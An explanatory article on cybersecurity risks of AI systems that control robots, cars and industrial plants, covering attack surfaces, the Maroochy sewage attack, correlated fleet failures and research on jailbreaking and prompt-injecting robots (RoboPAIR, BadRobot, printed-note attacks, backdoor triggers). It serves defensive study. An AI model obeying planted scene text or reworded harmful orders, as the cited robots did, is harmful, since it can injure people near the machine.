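# Cybersecurity risk in AI systems that control physical machines

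## What does it mean for an AI system to control a machine?

An AI system controls a machine when its outputs move or adjust that machine, either directly or through other software. Such a system is an AI controller. Examples include the software that steers a driverless taxi and a model that sets a furnace's target temperature. A chatbot that writes a report about the furnace is not an AI controller unless someone connects its output to the burner's controls.

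Automatic control is much older than AI. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting on its dial and switches the heating on or off. Some controllers now compute their commands using machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. These controllers still operate in the same repeating loop of measurement and correction.

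### The control loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, describes that loop in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial systems. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the process should hold, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, turns the command into physical action. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

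A warehouse robot, for example, carries bins from shelves to a packing station. Halfway down an aisle, its laser scanner returns a cluster of distances of about three metres, and its camera captures an image with a brown shape near the middle. Software combines these readings with a count of wheel turns and a stored map to estimate that the robot is beside shelf 14, moving at one metre per second, and that a carton lies on the floor ahead, slightly right of centre. A planner uses that estimate to work out a path that passes the carton on the left at half speed. The resulting command sets one speed for the left wheel and a slightly higher one for the right. The motors turn the wheels, moving the robot a little further down the aisle and turning it a few degrees to the left. The scanner's next sweep therefore returns different distances, and the software computes the estimate, plan and command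 again.

Smaller loops run inside this one. The planner's wheel speed becomes the set point for a circuit in the motor, which counts the wheel's turns and raises the current when a heavy bin slows it down. NIST gives cycle times for such nested loops that range from milliseconds to minutes. The motor circuit has no information about the carton and keeps the wheel at whatever speed the planner sets, so if the planner sets the wrong target, the circuit will still follow it accurately and move the machine in the wrong direction.

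For robots built on foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then put to many uses), Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, such as "bring bin 14 to packing"; mₜ is the history and stored information available at time t; and oₜ is the raw observation. sₜ is the estimate of the world, hₜ is the model's internal reasoning, pₜ is the plan, and aₜ is the executable action. The action produces a new state of the robot, rₜ₊₁, and a new state of its surroundings, xₜ₊₁, from which the next observation comes.

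The time subscripts matter because an error in one round can carry over into the next. If the estimate puts the carton twenty centimetres too far to the right, the robot passes too close to it, the camera gets a worse view, and the next estimate may be further off. The purpose of feedback is to correct such mistakes, and a fresh reading often does, but when it does not, the error grows. Liu and colleagues list this accumulation as one difference between a robot and a model that only produces text, along with irreversible mistakes such as a collision or a dropped load.

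A language model can plan a robot's actions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into modules. When a worker types "clear aisle 6", the planning module breaks the order into steps. A translation module converts the steps into calls to software functions, short scripts or basic motor commands, which the motors and grippers carry out. The perception module then returns the result to the planning module, which can revise the remaining steps. This arrangement is flexible, but Huang and colleagues report that two wordings of the same order can make a robot behave differently.

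A vision-language-action model (VLA) merges most of this chain. It takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, with no separate planner or translator in between. Liu and colleagues note that the estimate, the reasoning and the plan may then have no explicit form. An engineer who wants to know why the warehouse robot turned left can look up the plan if the robot is modular, but may find none if it runs on a VLA.

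### Advice, targets and movements

AI can occupy different points in a machine's control loop, and its position determines what other steps lie between the model's output and the machine's movement.

The most cautious arrangement is AI that advises a person. In the warehouse, a model might analyse motor currents and predict that a bearing on one robot will soon fail; a supervisor then decides whether to take the robot out of service. This is not strictly an AI controller, since the supervisor's decision adjusts the machine. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, report in guidance written with seven partner bodies that equipment vendors increasingly build models for operators into their devices, including models that predict how a power grid's frequency will move. Their hypothetical example is a system that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead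 and cut downtime by a quarter. They warn that a wrong prediction may lead the owner to replace equipment too early, which is a modest harm.

The AI's role stays modest only if the operator checks its recommendations, because an operator who approves them all without reading them has in practice handed over control. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand and can overlook a danger because the model missed it.

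In a second arrangement, the AI sets targets and conventional controllers act to meet them. Fleet software in the warehouse could give each robot a destination and a top speed, while the robot's ordinary navigation handles the driving. Large plants already have the structure for this. NIST describes how, in the distributed control system of a refinery or chemical works, a supervisory controller sends targets, called set points, to field controllers, which operate the valves and motors using the set points and their own sensor readings. When AI is used to optimise a plant, a learned model chooses some of the set points, such as the combination of temperatures and flows that yields the same product with less energy.

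It is hard to establish how many plants work this way in 2026. CISA and ASD's ACSC list established and potential uses of AI together and name no sites. They advise operators to limit active control by AI where no person is in the loop, and caution that problems can escalate before staff notice. The advice seems to address a choice operators actually face, but it doesn't show how many have chosen to give AI such control.

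AI that issues movement commands itself is far easier to document because it operates on public roads. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 markets, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) cites state regulator data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October. Unnamed people familiar with the company's plans told the news site Semafor that the fleet would grow fivefold within 14 months, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

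Waymo claims that its cars had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, and estimates that they prevented injuries to at least 841 people. The estimate compares real crashes with the crashes that human drivers would have had, which nobody can observe.

Passengers in these cars do not serve as backup drivers. Waymo forbids them to touch the controls, and in eight areas it lets teenagers from 13 to 17 ride without an adult, Infobae reports. If something goes wrong, a support team can talk to the passenger and send another car. In November 2026 the company suspended freeway rides everywhere after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, but it kept operating on city streets, according to Dnistran in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

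A robot run by a VLA is like the taxi in that the model's output directly determines how the machine moves. Unlike the taxi, the robot accepts instructions in ordinary language and may handle objects that its developers never listed.

### Industrial plants and their network levels

Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. OT runs power stations and water works, as well as building heating and door locks. Office staff can restart a frozen computer, but a chemical process may not tolerate the interruption, so its owner may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT often lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Much OT therefore lacks features such as encryption. Older OT ran on specialised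 hardware that was isolated from other networks, but owners have since connected much of it to ordinary networks for remote access and business reporting.

Much of OT relies on the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. An engineer writes its program, and the PLC repeats it continuously. In the warehouse, a PLC might run the conveyor at the packing station, starting the belt when a light beam detects a bin and stopping it when the bin reaches the scale.

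Dangerous processes, such as those in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities, often have a safety instrumented system (SIS) in addition to the ordinary controller. The SIS has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. If the pressure in a reactor climbs too high, the SIS opens a relief valve or cuts the feed, whatever the ordinary controller is commanding. Engineers traditionally kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the control system so that a failure in one would leave the other intact, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. A bumper switch that cuts power to the warehouse robot's motors, with no software in between, applies the same idea on a small scale.

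Engineers use the Purdue model to describe which computers communicate with each other. It sorts industrial networks into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The table follows the version from CISA and ASD's ACSC, with the warehouse added for illustration.

| Level | What sits there | In the warehouse | Established and potential AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
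| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Light beams, conveyor motors | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that runs the conveyor | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control software for one process | The screen for the packing line | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
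| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and databases of past readings | The system that assigns bins to robots | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Orders, stock and accounts | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data |

Older types of predictive models are the most common at levels 0 to 3. Language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant, several steps removed from controlling any valve.

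Industrial plants keep language models at a distance from machinery, but the same separation can't be assumed for the robots that work inside them. In a robot that plans with a language model, the model is part of the same control loop as the wheel motors, and the camera, planner and motor controller may all share one chassis. If the model runs on a remote server, the loop also extends outside the building.

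### Safety and security

Safety means protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm, whatever its cause. Security means protecting a system against deliberate interference. Specialists usually divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the system works when its users need it).

Suppose the warehouse robot drives into a pallet because its estimate contained no obstacle. Sunlight had glared off the plastic wrapping and washed out the camera image. This is a safety failure. Now suppose someone had tampered with the camera so that its images showed an empty aisle. The estimate again contains no obstacle, the planner issues the same command, and the robot hits the pallet at the same speed. This is also a safety failure, but it was caused by a security breach, specifically a breach of integrity.

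The two cases call for different reasoning, even if the damage is identical. The warehouse can count how often glare occurs and estimate how often it will cause a collision, but it cannot do this for an intruder, who may wait until a worker is standing beside the pallet. A second camera at a different angle helps a great deal against glare, because sunlight rarely blinds both. It helps much less against someone who has broken into the software that handles both images. NIST likewise says that redundancy in industrial systems may not be enough against a malicious attack. A blind over the window will keep blocking the glare, but an intruder may respond to a new defence by looking for another way in.

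The failures that led to the California freeway ban were accidental, as far as anyone has reported. Three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a pattern of such incursions, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said that its recent encounters with construction zones on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions. Neither Waymo nor the department mentioned tampering. Road workers would have faced the same danger if an attacker had corrupted the cars' information so that they treated a closed lane as open.

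Security can also fail without physical harm, as when a thief copies the warehouse's floor plan. Sometimes safety and security conflict. A password on the conveyor's control panel keeps strangers out, but it also delays a worker who needs to stop the belt because a colleague's sleeve is caught in it. NIST considers a security measure unacceptable if it impairs safety.

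## What can an attacker reach in an AI controller that a human operator does not have?

A forklift driver relies on what she sees and hears and on her memory of the building. A warehouse robot relies on camera images, laser distance measurements, a stored map, orders sent over the network, notes from earlier jobs and the numbers set in its model during training. An attacker who can alter any one of these can change where the robot drives without touching its motors. A system's attack surface is the full set of such entry points.

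An attacker has more ways to attack a robot than a human driver. But an attacker can also lie to the driver, bribe her or threaten her, so a fair comparison has to include the weaknesses of both.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system that gives it more power. In the warehouse robot, one such point is where a brown shape in the camera image becomes a carton that the planner treats as a fact. Liu and colleagues place a boundary at every such step in the control loop, because false information that crosses it gains the authority of the part it enters.

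For a robot that runs on a VLA, most of this fits into one line. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the robot's policy, the rule that turns its inputs into movements, as

π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)

This is the probability that the robot makes movement aₜ, given everything it has observed so far (o≤ₜ) and the instruction in words (l). The subscript θ stands for the model's internal numbers. An attacker can change the instruction or tamper with the observations, which include camera images and, in some robots, readings of the robot's own joints. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which determines θ, long before the robot reaches the warehouse.

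Li and colleagues regard training data as a separate attack surface, because developers often collect robot demonstrations from varied sources that may be unvetted. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, combines about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. A warehouse that buys a robot could hardly check every demonstration. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also contain a language model and inherit its weaknesses, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker places text, speech or images where the model will process them as instructions.

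### Twelve surfaces in five layers

Robots with separate planners, memories and network services have more boundaries than that formula can show. Liu and colleagues group twelve attack surfaces into five layers, running roughly from model training to motor movement.

The development and supply-chain layer has one surface, which covers training data, the model and components from other firms. Suppose a contractor who records demonstrations for the robot's maker adds some that teach the robot to drop its load whenever a yellow glove is in view. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The warehouse's acceptance tests will probably miss it, because attackers design good backdoors to leave ordinary performance intact. Liu and colleagues conclude that success on normal tasks does not establish that a model is trustworthy.

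Five surfaces make up the layer of incoming information:

- User instructions. Someone picks up a supervisor's unlocked tablet and orders the robot to take bin 14 to the loading dock.
- Context and memory. An intruder adds a false note to the robot's record of past jobs, saying that aisle 6 is always empty at night.
- Text and signs in the scene. A sheet of paper on a shelf tells robots to leave their bins on the floor, and the robot obeys.
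- Perception and sensors. A bright light aimed at the camera hides a pallet.
- World state and position. The camera and scanner work perfectly, but an intruder changes the stored estimate so that the robot's position is two metres out.

A falsified position is hard to detect. It can make the planner send the robot into a rack even while following the supervisor's order correctly. Software that screens for malicious wording will find none, because the attacker hasn't changed the instruction.

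The third layer covers decisions. At the surface of internal reasoning, an attacker with access to the running model might alter its intermediate calculations so that the carton no longer affects them. At the planning surface, the attacker might swap two steps so that the robot releases a bin before it reaches the packing table. The remaining surface is the action interface, where a plan turns into code, a software call or a motor command. The plan may still read "go to packing at half speed" while the number in the software call has changed to full speed. Liu and colleagues take this possible mismatch as the main reason that filtering a robot's language is not enough. A VLA may also produce no plan to filter.

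The infrastructure layer has two attack surfaces. The first is networks, outside services and middleware (the software that passes messages between a robot's parts). An attacker might intercept the traffic between the robot and a remote model and replace the model's reply. The second is communication between robots. For example, a hijacked robot could falsely report that an aisle is blocked, causing the rest of the fleet to take a detour.

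The last layer, physical execution, has one attack surface. The attacker acts directly on the robot's movement or on its ability to run at all. For example, an attacker could repeatedly trigger the robot's halt function until it stands idle in front of a fire exit, which can be harmful even without any dangerous movement.

### Where an attack enters

Liu and colleagues class every attack by the first boundary it crosses, however far its effects travel. They write an attack as

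A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is the first compromised boundary, M is the method, P is the path through later boundaries and E is the final effect.

In the example of the sheet of paper on the shelf, the camera reads the text correctly, the planner treats it as an order, and the robot sets a bin down in the aisle, where a worker trips over it. B₀ is the text in the scene, M is prompt injection, P runs through the plan and the command that lowers the bin, and E is the injury. The attacker could make the robot set the bin in the same spot, and cause the same injury, by aiming a light pattern at the camera so that the bare floor looks like the packing table. B₀ would then be perception, because the raw image is the first thing to go wrong.

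The practical reason for the rule is that the two cases need different remedies. A better camera would not help against the paper, because the robot read it correctly. The robot needed a limit on whose words count as orders, and that limit would not help against the light.

The rule also distinguishes planting a backdoor from triggering it. If the yellow glove appears two years after the contractor corrupted the training data, the attack still counts as a supply-chain attack, even though the trigger came through the camera.

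For mixed cases, Liu and colleagues provide twelve yes-or-no questions, one for each surface, and the first "yes" determines the surface. Some cases remain unclear. An intruder who enters the robot's internal network and swaps the camera images on their way to the model seems to have breached the network first, but the question about sensor data comes five places before the one about networks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their coding takes judgement, especially for VLAs.

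### What researchers have studied

The survey covers 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to 15 August 2026. Thirty of the attack records date from 2026. One record can cover several surfaces, so the columns below add up to more than those totals.

| Layer | Surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, data and components | 16 | 12 |
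| Incoming information | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| | Text and signs in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| | Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| | World state and position | 4 | 8 |
| Decisions | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| | Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| | Action interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Middleware, networks, outside services | 6 | 2 |
| | Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
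| Physical execution | Movement and availability | 5 | 18 |

Perception and action interfaces are the most common attack surfaces, with 29 attack records each, half of the collection. In the survey's full list, all 29 action-interface records also include at least one other surface, usually an earlier one such as a camera image or a user's instruction. This suggests that attacks often take effect at the action interface but less often begin there.

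Defences are even more concentrated at that point, which accounts for 46 of 61 records. Engineers who cannot fully trust a model put a check between its output and the motors. Liu and colleagues support such checks but add that a check on the next movement can miss a poisoned memory or a forged position, because each movement may look reasonable by itself.

Context and memory has only two attack records, but that does not show it is safe. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts measure researchers' attention, not the likelihood of a real-world attack. Perception and action attract papers partly because VLAs are fashionable and because image and movement errors are easy to score. The survey also includes conventional robot security work only when it involves a robot built on a foundation model. This excludes most such work and must lower the count of six for networks and middleware.

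### The same job done by a person

An attacker cannot control the forklift driver's hands over a network. To make her hit a pallet, the attacker has to deceive her, win her cooperation or tamper with the truck. The robot's wheels, however, turn on whatever command reaches the motor controller, and if its model runs on a remote server, that command has crossed networks the warehouse does not own. The contrast is only partial, because a caller posing as the site manager can also reach the driver from another continent, though she can check the story by ringing back or looking out of the window.

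An attacker may well be able to obtain a copy of the model that controls a machine. Li and colleagues list OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters that its developers released openly, and note that recent vision-language-action models build on open language models such as LLaMA. With a copy, the attacker can try thousands of variations in private and use only the one that works. He has no copy of a human driver to practise on, and a failed attempt to fool her puts her on guard.

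An attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, "black-box" if the attacker can only send it inputs from outside, and "grey-box" if it falls in between. Huang and colleagues consider white-box attacks the most powerful but the least practical, because they normally require a malicious insider or a complete leak. They are more practical against robots that run an open model with few changes, because much of what an insider would reveal is already public, though the owner's passwords and motor settings may stay secret.

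A corrupted software update can replace the robot's model overnight, as quickly as a legitimate one. The driver learns over weeks, and if a revised manual included an instruction to ignore people in aisle 6, she would question it. But a manufacturer can also fix a flaw in every robot with one update, while a supervisor has to retrain the drivers one at a time, and some of them will forget.

An attacker can plant false entries in an AI controller's memory, which he can scarcely do to a person. A false instruction placed in front of a robot's camera usually stops working when someone removes it. But if the robot has stored the instruction, the software may retrieve it in later jobs as experience, so one brief intrusion can affect many tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic summaries can compress the false entry and embed it more firmly in the record. A human operator can misremember,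 and a colleague can mislead her about what happened last week, but no outsider can edit her memory directly. The closest human equivalent is a forged entry in the shift log, but she at least knows that somebody wrote it.

A human driver who saw a sheet of paper on a shelf with an instruction written on it would probably wonder who put it there. A robot that plans with a language model receives the paper's text and its supervisor's order in much the same form. Unless its designers have marked the text as a description of the scene and the order as a command, the model may act on either. Liu and colleagues call this a problem of semantic authority. A filter for dangerous sentences does not solve it, because the wording may be harmless.

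People also obey signs without checking where they came from, though this weakness is worse in robots. A stranger in a reflective jacket with a "road closed" board would divert most drivers. Designers cannot simply tell a driverless taxi to ignore writing, because it must obey stop signs and temporary speed limits.

### Deception, grudges and insiders

Human operators also have some of these attack surfaces. An attacker can deceive them with false orders and forged logs, or block their view with smoke. People also have weaknesses that a model does not, such as accepting bribes, giving in to threats to their families and holding grudges.

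Replacing a human operator with a model removes one person who might do these things, but other people still record the demonstrations, maintain the software and hold the passwords. Some of them work for suppliers that the warehouse has never visited. Such a person carried out one of the first widely known attacks on a control system, which targeted the sewage network of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, and involved no AI.

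Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, reconstruct an attack on a sewage network largely from court records. The network had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands by radio from a control centre. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for about two years for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job the following month. He then drove around the area with a stolen pumping-station computer, a radio and a laptop with the contractor's configuration software. He sent commands to the stations on at least 46 occasions up to 23 April 2000. Pumps stopped when they should have run, and alarms failed to reach the control centre. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

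The network accepted the intruder's messages because his computer used the number of a genuine station. An investigator, Mr Yager, traced corrupt messages to station 14 but found nothing wrong there. He renumbered the real station as 3, so that any further messages marked 14 had to be false, but the intruder then switched to number 1.

The staff first blamed the faults on installation errors, but reinstalling the software did not help. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system kept no logs until the contractor added a recording program in early February, and nearly two months of faults passed before its engineers confirmed on 16 March that a person was responsible. The attack continued, and because the central computer could not control the pumps properly, the council sent workers to run them by hand. They could not keep up, and the big overflow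 came on 26 March. The attack cost the council A$176,000 and the contractor more than A$500,000, and the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. An appeal court set aside six of his convictions in 2002 but left the sentence unchanged, according to the case history on the legal database Queensland Judgments.

Abrams and Weiss call the attacker the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the council he attacked. He did not need to deceive or bribe the council's operators, because he could bypass them. They saw the sewage network only through its software, so once he could send false messages and silence alarms, their screens no longer showed what the pumps were doing.

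An operator at a screen already depends on sensors, a display of the plant's state, a network and the devices that carry out commands. These correspond to four of the twelve surfaces in Liu and colleagues' list, and all four remain if the owner replaces her with an AI controller. The AI adds a model that an attacker can corrupt in training or study from a copy, and a memory that an attacker can edit. It may also obey instructions that an attacker places in its surroundings. The owner also loses a person who can look at the plant directly and use common sense. In Maroochy, such people found the intruder, though too late to prevent the spill.

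### One flaw in a thousand machines

Copying has a further consequence, because identical controllers share their mistakes. Imagine 1,000 machines that each fail once in 1,000 years on average, independently of one another. The owner should expect 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 failure a year. The number of failures in any given year, N, then closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and unconnected events. With an average of one, it reads

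P(N = k) = e⁻¹ / k!

This gives a 37% chance of a year without failures, the same chance of exactly one, and an 18% chance of two. For ten or more, the terms from k = 10 upwards add up to

P(N ≥ 10) = e⁻¹ × (1/10! + 1/11! + 1/12! + …) ≈ 0.00000011

or about 1 in 9 million.

If the machines instead fail only through a flaw they all share, which an attacker exploits against the whole fleet once in 1,000 years on average, the expected number of failures is still one a year. But all 1,000 machines fail together in one year out of 1,000, on average, and none fail in the other years. The chance of ten or more failures in a year is now 1 in 1,000, about 9,000 times the earlier figure of 1 in 9 million. Even if the attack came only once in 100,000 years, a year with ten or more failures would be about 90 times as likely as in the first fleet.

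An owner can learn little about this danger from a good record. Over ten years, the fleet with independent faults should have ten failures, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. The fleet with the shared flaw has a 99% chance of no failures over the same period, so an owner who compared the two records would probably prefer it.

The rates here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and no one can state such a rate for a real flaw. An attacker who learns of a flaw can also choose when to exploit it, so the average wait may not predict when the failure will happen. The figure of 1,000 out of 1,000 is an upper limit, because some machines will be switched off or running a different version. Human operators are not fully independent either. Drivers who learned from the same faulty manual will repeat its mistake, and one convincing hoax can fool a whole shift. But operators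 differ in experience and temperament, so it is more likely that at least one will hesitate, whereas identical models given the same input will tend to make the same error.

Large simultaneous failures have already happened, apparently without an attacker. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. A company that can quickly rescue passengers from one stalled car is unlikely to have enough staff to do the same for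 a hundred at once.

The common cause can be outside the cars. In December 2025, a power cut caused many of Waymo's taxis to stop in San Francisco, according to the same report.

The Wuhan failure also affected companies whose cars had kept running. China stopped issuing new licences nationwide, which prevented every operator from adding vehicles or expanding to new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Officials resumed issuing licences after an industry-wide review that ended in late June, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports. As of that July report, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, so outsiders could not judge whether someone could cause the same failure on purpose.

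## How can an attacker mislead the AI model itself?

An attacker who misleads the AI model controlling a robot may not have to break into anything, because the model then issues the harmful command itself, with the robot's normal authority. In the Maroochy attack, by contrast, Vitek Boden needed a stolen pumping-station computer to send false commands.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), selects each action aₜ based on an instruction l and its observations so far, o≤ₜ. An attacker can mislead the model by changing the instruction, placing written text where it will become part of the observations, falsifying the signals that make up the observations, or corrupting the model's parameters θ during training.

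Researchers have tried all four approaches in laboratories or simulators, with some success rates near 100%. The rates are hard to compare because in some experiments a paragraph of text counts as a success, while in others the robot has to move.

### Malicious instructions

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a request whose wording gets the model to comply anyway, for example by presenting the task as a scene in a film.

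Most jailbreaks aim to extract forbidden text from a chatbot, but RoboPAIR, the method presented in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), aims to make a robot move. It builds on PAIR, an automated attack on chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a request, the target model answers it, and a third model, the judge, scores from one to ten how fully the answer complies. The attacking model then uses the score to write a better request. Against robots, PAIR often produced useless answers, such as an essay instead of code, or code that called functions the robot did not have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and adds a fourth model, which scores whether the robot could run the answer. The search ends when both scores are high enough or after ten rounds.

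The team tested three systems. Dolphins, an open driving model from Nvidia, received short video clips of traffic and returned driving plans. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The Go2, a robot dog sold by the Chinese company Unitree, passed spoken commands to what was probably GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful tasks, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. The table gives the number of successes out of 35 attempts.

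| How the researchers asked | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second request with fewer details, after a refusal | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Request inside a fixed, hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to filter requests. After a refusal, the researchers asked only for the movement, without the harmful purpose, and the robots nearly always complied. Robey and colleagues argue that whether a robot's action is harmful depends on its surroundings. The same request to walk forward is harmless in an empty room and dangerous when someone is in the way.

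This also limits what the experiment shows. A Go2 that "delivered a bomb" had walked forward one metre and sat down. The result of a separate test was more worrying. The Go2's list of functions included a switch for obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got the robot to turn it off, which was enough to make it collide with whatever was in its path.

The sample is also small. If RoboPAIR's true success rate were 92%, it would succeed in 35 straight attempts about one time in 20. The figures may not describe robots on sale in 2026, because the language models date from 2024 or earlier and the researchers informed all three manufacturers before publishing.

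Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks did badly in a second early study, *BadRobot* (2024). Zhang and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts of five types and tested them on robot-controlling models in a digital environment. Direct malicious requests worked about 25% of the time, compared with 14% for the most successful type of jailbreak. The jailbreaks conflicted with the role that developers had assigned to the model, so a model might accept the malicious request but stop acting as a robot controller and produce no usable movement.

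Zhang and colleagues then designed three attacks for robots. They tested well-known research systems, including Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the robot's program. Placing the request in a role-play succeeded in 83% of cases on average. Exploiting the mismatch between a model's words and its actions succeeded in 66%, and exploiting gaps in the model's knowledge of what is dangerous succeeded in 65%.

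A VLA needs a different attack, because it may never produce a sentence in which it could refuse. Li and colleagues explain that many VLAs divide movements into tokens, the small units in which language models write, and output them one after another as if they were words. Methods that force a chatbot to write a chosen sentence can therefore force a VLA to make a chosen movement. The attacker searches for a piece of added text, s, that makes the movement a* as probable as possible:

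max over s of π_θ(a* | o≤ₜ, l + s)

The added text can be gibberish to a human reader. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jones and colleagues adapted chatbot attacks to VLAs in 2025 and gained complete control over the robots' actions. The result seems to come only from simulation, because *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier attacks and lists no test on a real robot for this one. *MuTRAP* adds that such strings often work only for the request the attacker computed them for, so the attacker may have to search for a new string when the supervisor gives a new order.

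### Text placed in the scene

An attacker can give a robot a malicious order by leaving a written message where its camera will see it. This doesn't require access to the robot's microphone, app or task queue.

A robot can follow the wrong source even when its camera works perfectly, as with the sheet of paper on the warehouse shelf. The error occurs when the model treats the note as an authorized instruction.

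Burbano and colleagues built an attack of this kind called CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"). UC Santa Cruz describes the work as the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems that act in the physical world, and warns that text on signs or posters could mislead self-driving cars and drones. Samarakoon and colleagues report that Burbano's team used an optimisation procedure to generate the signs, then tested them on driving, drone and navigation tasks.

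Samarakoon and colleagues used plain printed notes to attack vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They photographed a table from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note below the baskets. In each trial, a model received a photograph and an order to put a fruit in the blue basket. It returned a plan that named an item and a basket, and the attack succeeded if the plan matched the one in the note. The team wrote 20 attack notes and a harmless control note, and tested each with three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the order and three models. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

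The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The control note never changed the outcome. The table shows the team's results averaged over the three wordings of the order.

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 72% | 70% | 11% |
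| Contradicted the order | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Stated a different sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Imitated an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack succeeded more often against Gemini when the robot's order was more detailed. Its success rate was 41.2% when the order spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the order named only the destination. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when the order states a rule for the note to overwrite. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the order also contained a rule.

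In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation of its plan mentioned the note. This fits the diagnosis of misplaced authority, though the explanation may not accurately describe how the model arrived at the plan. In about 80% of the failed attacks on Qwen, its explanation did not mention the note, so its low figure does not necessarily mean that it was better at judging whom to obey. The team suspects that more conspicuous text would work better.

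No robot arm moved in any of these trials. The 5,670 trials covered only 567 distinct cases, and repeating each case ten times added little variety because the models were on their least random setting. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Masking all text in the photographs stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a warehouse robot from reading shelf numbers.

A moving robot also has to read the note. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of teams of robots, skipped this step by inserting the attacker's text directly into the model's list of observations. Its attack success rates are therefore an upper bound, because a robot reading real notes would miss or misread some of them.

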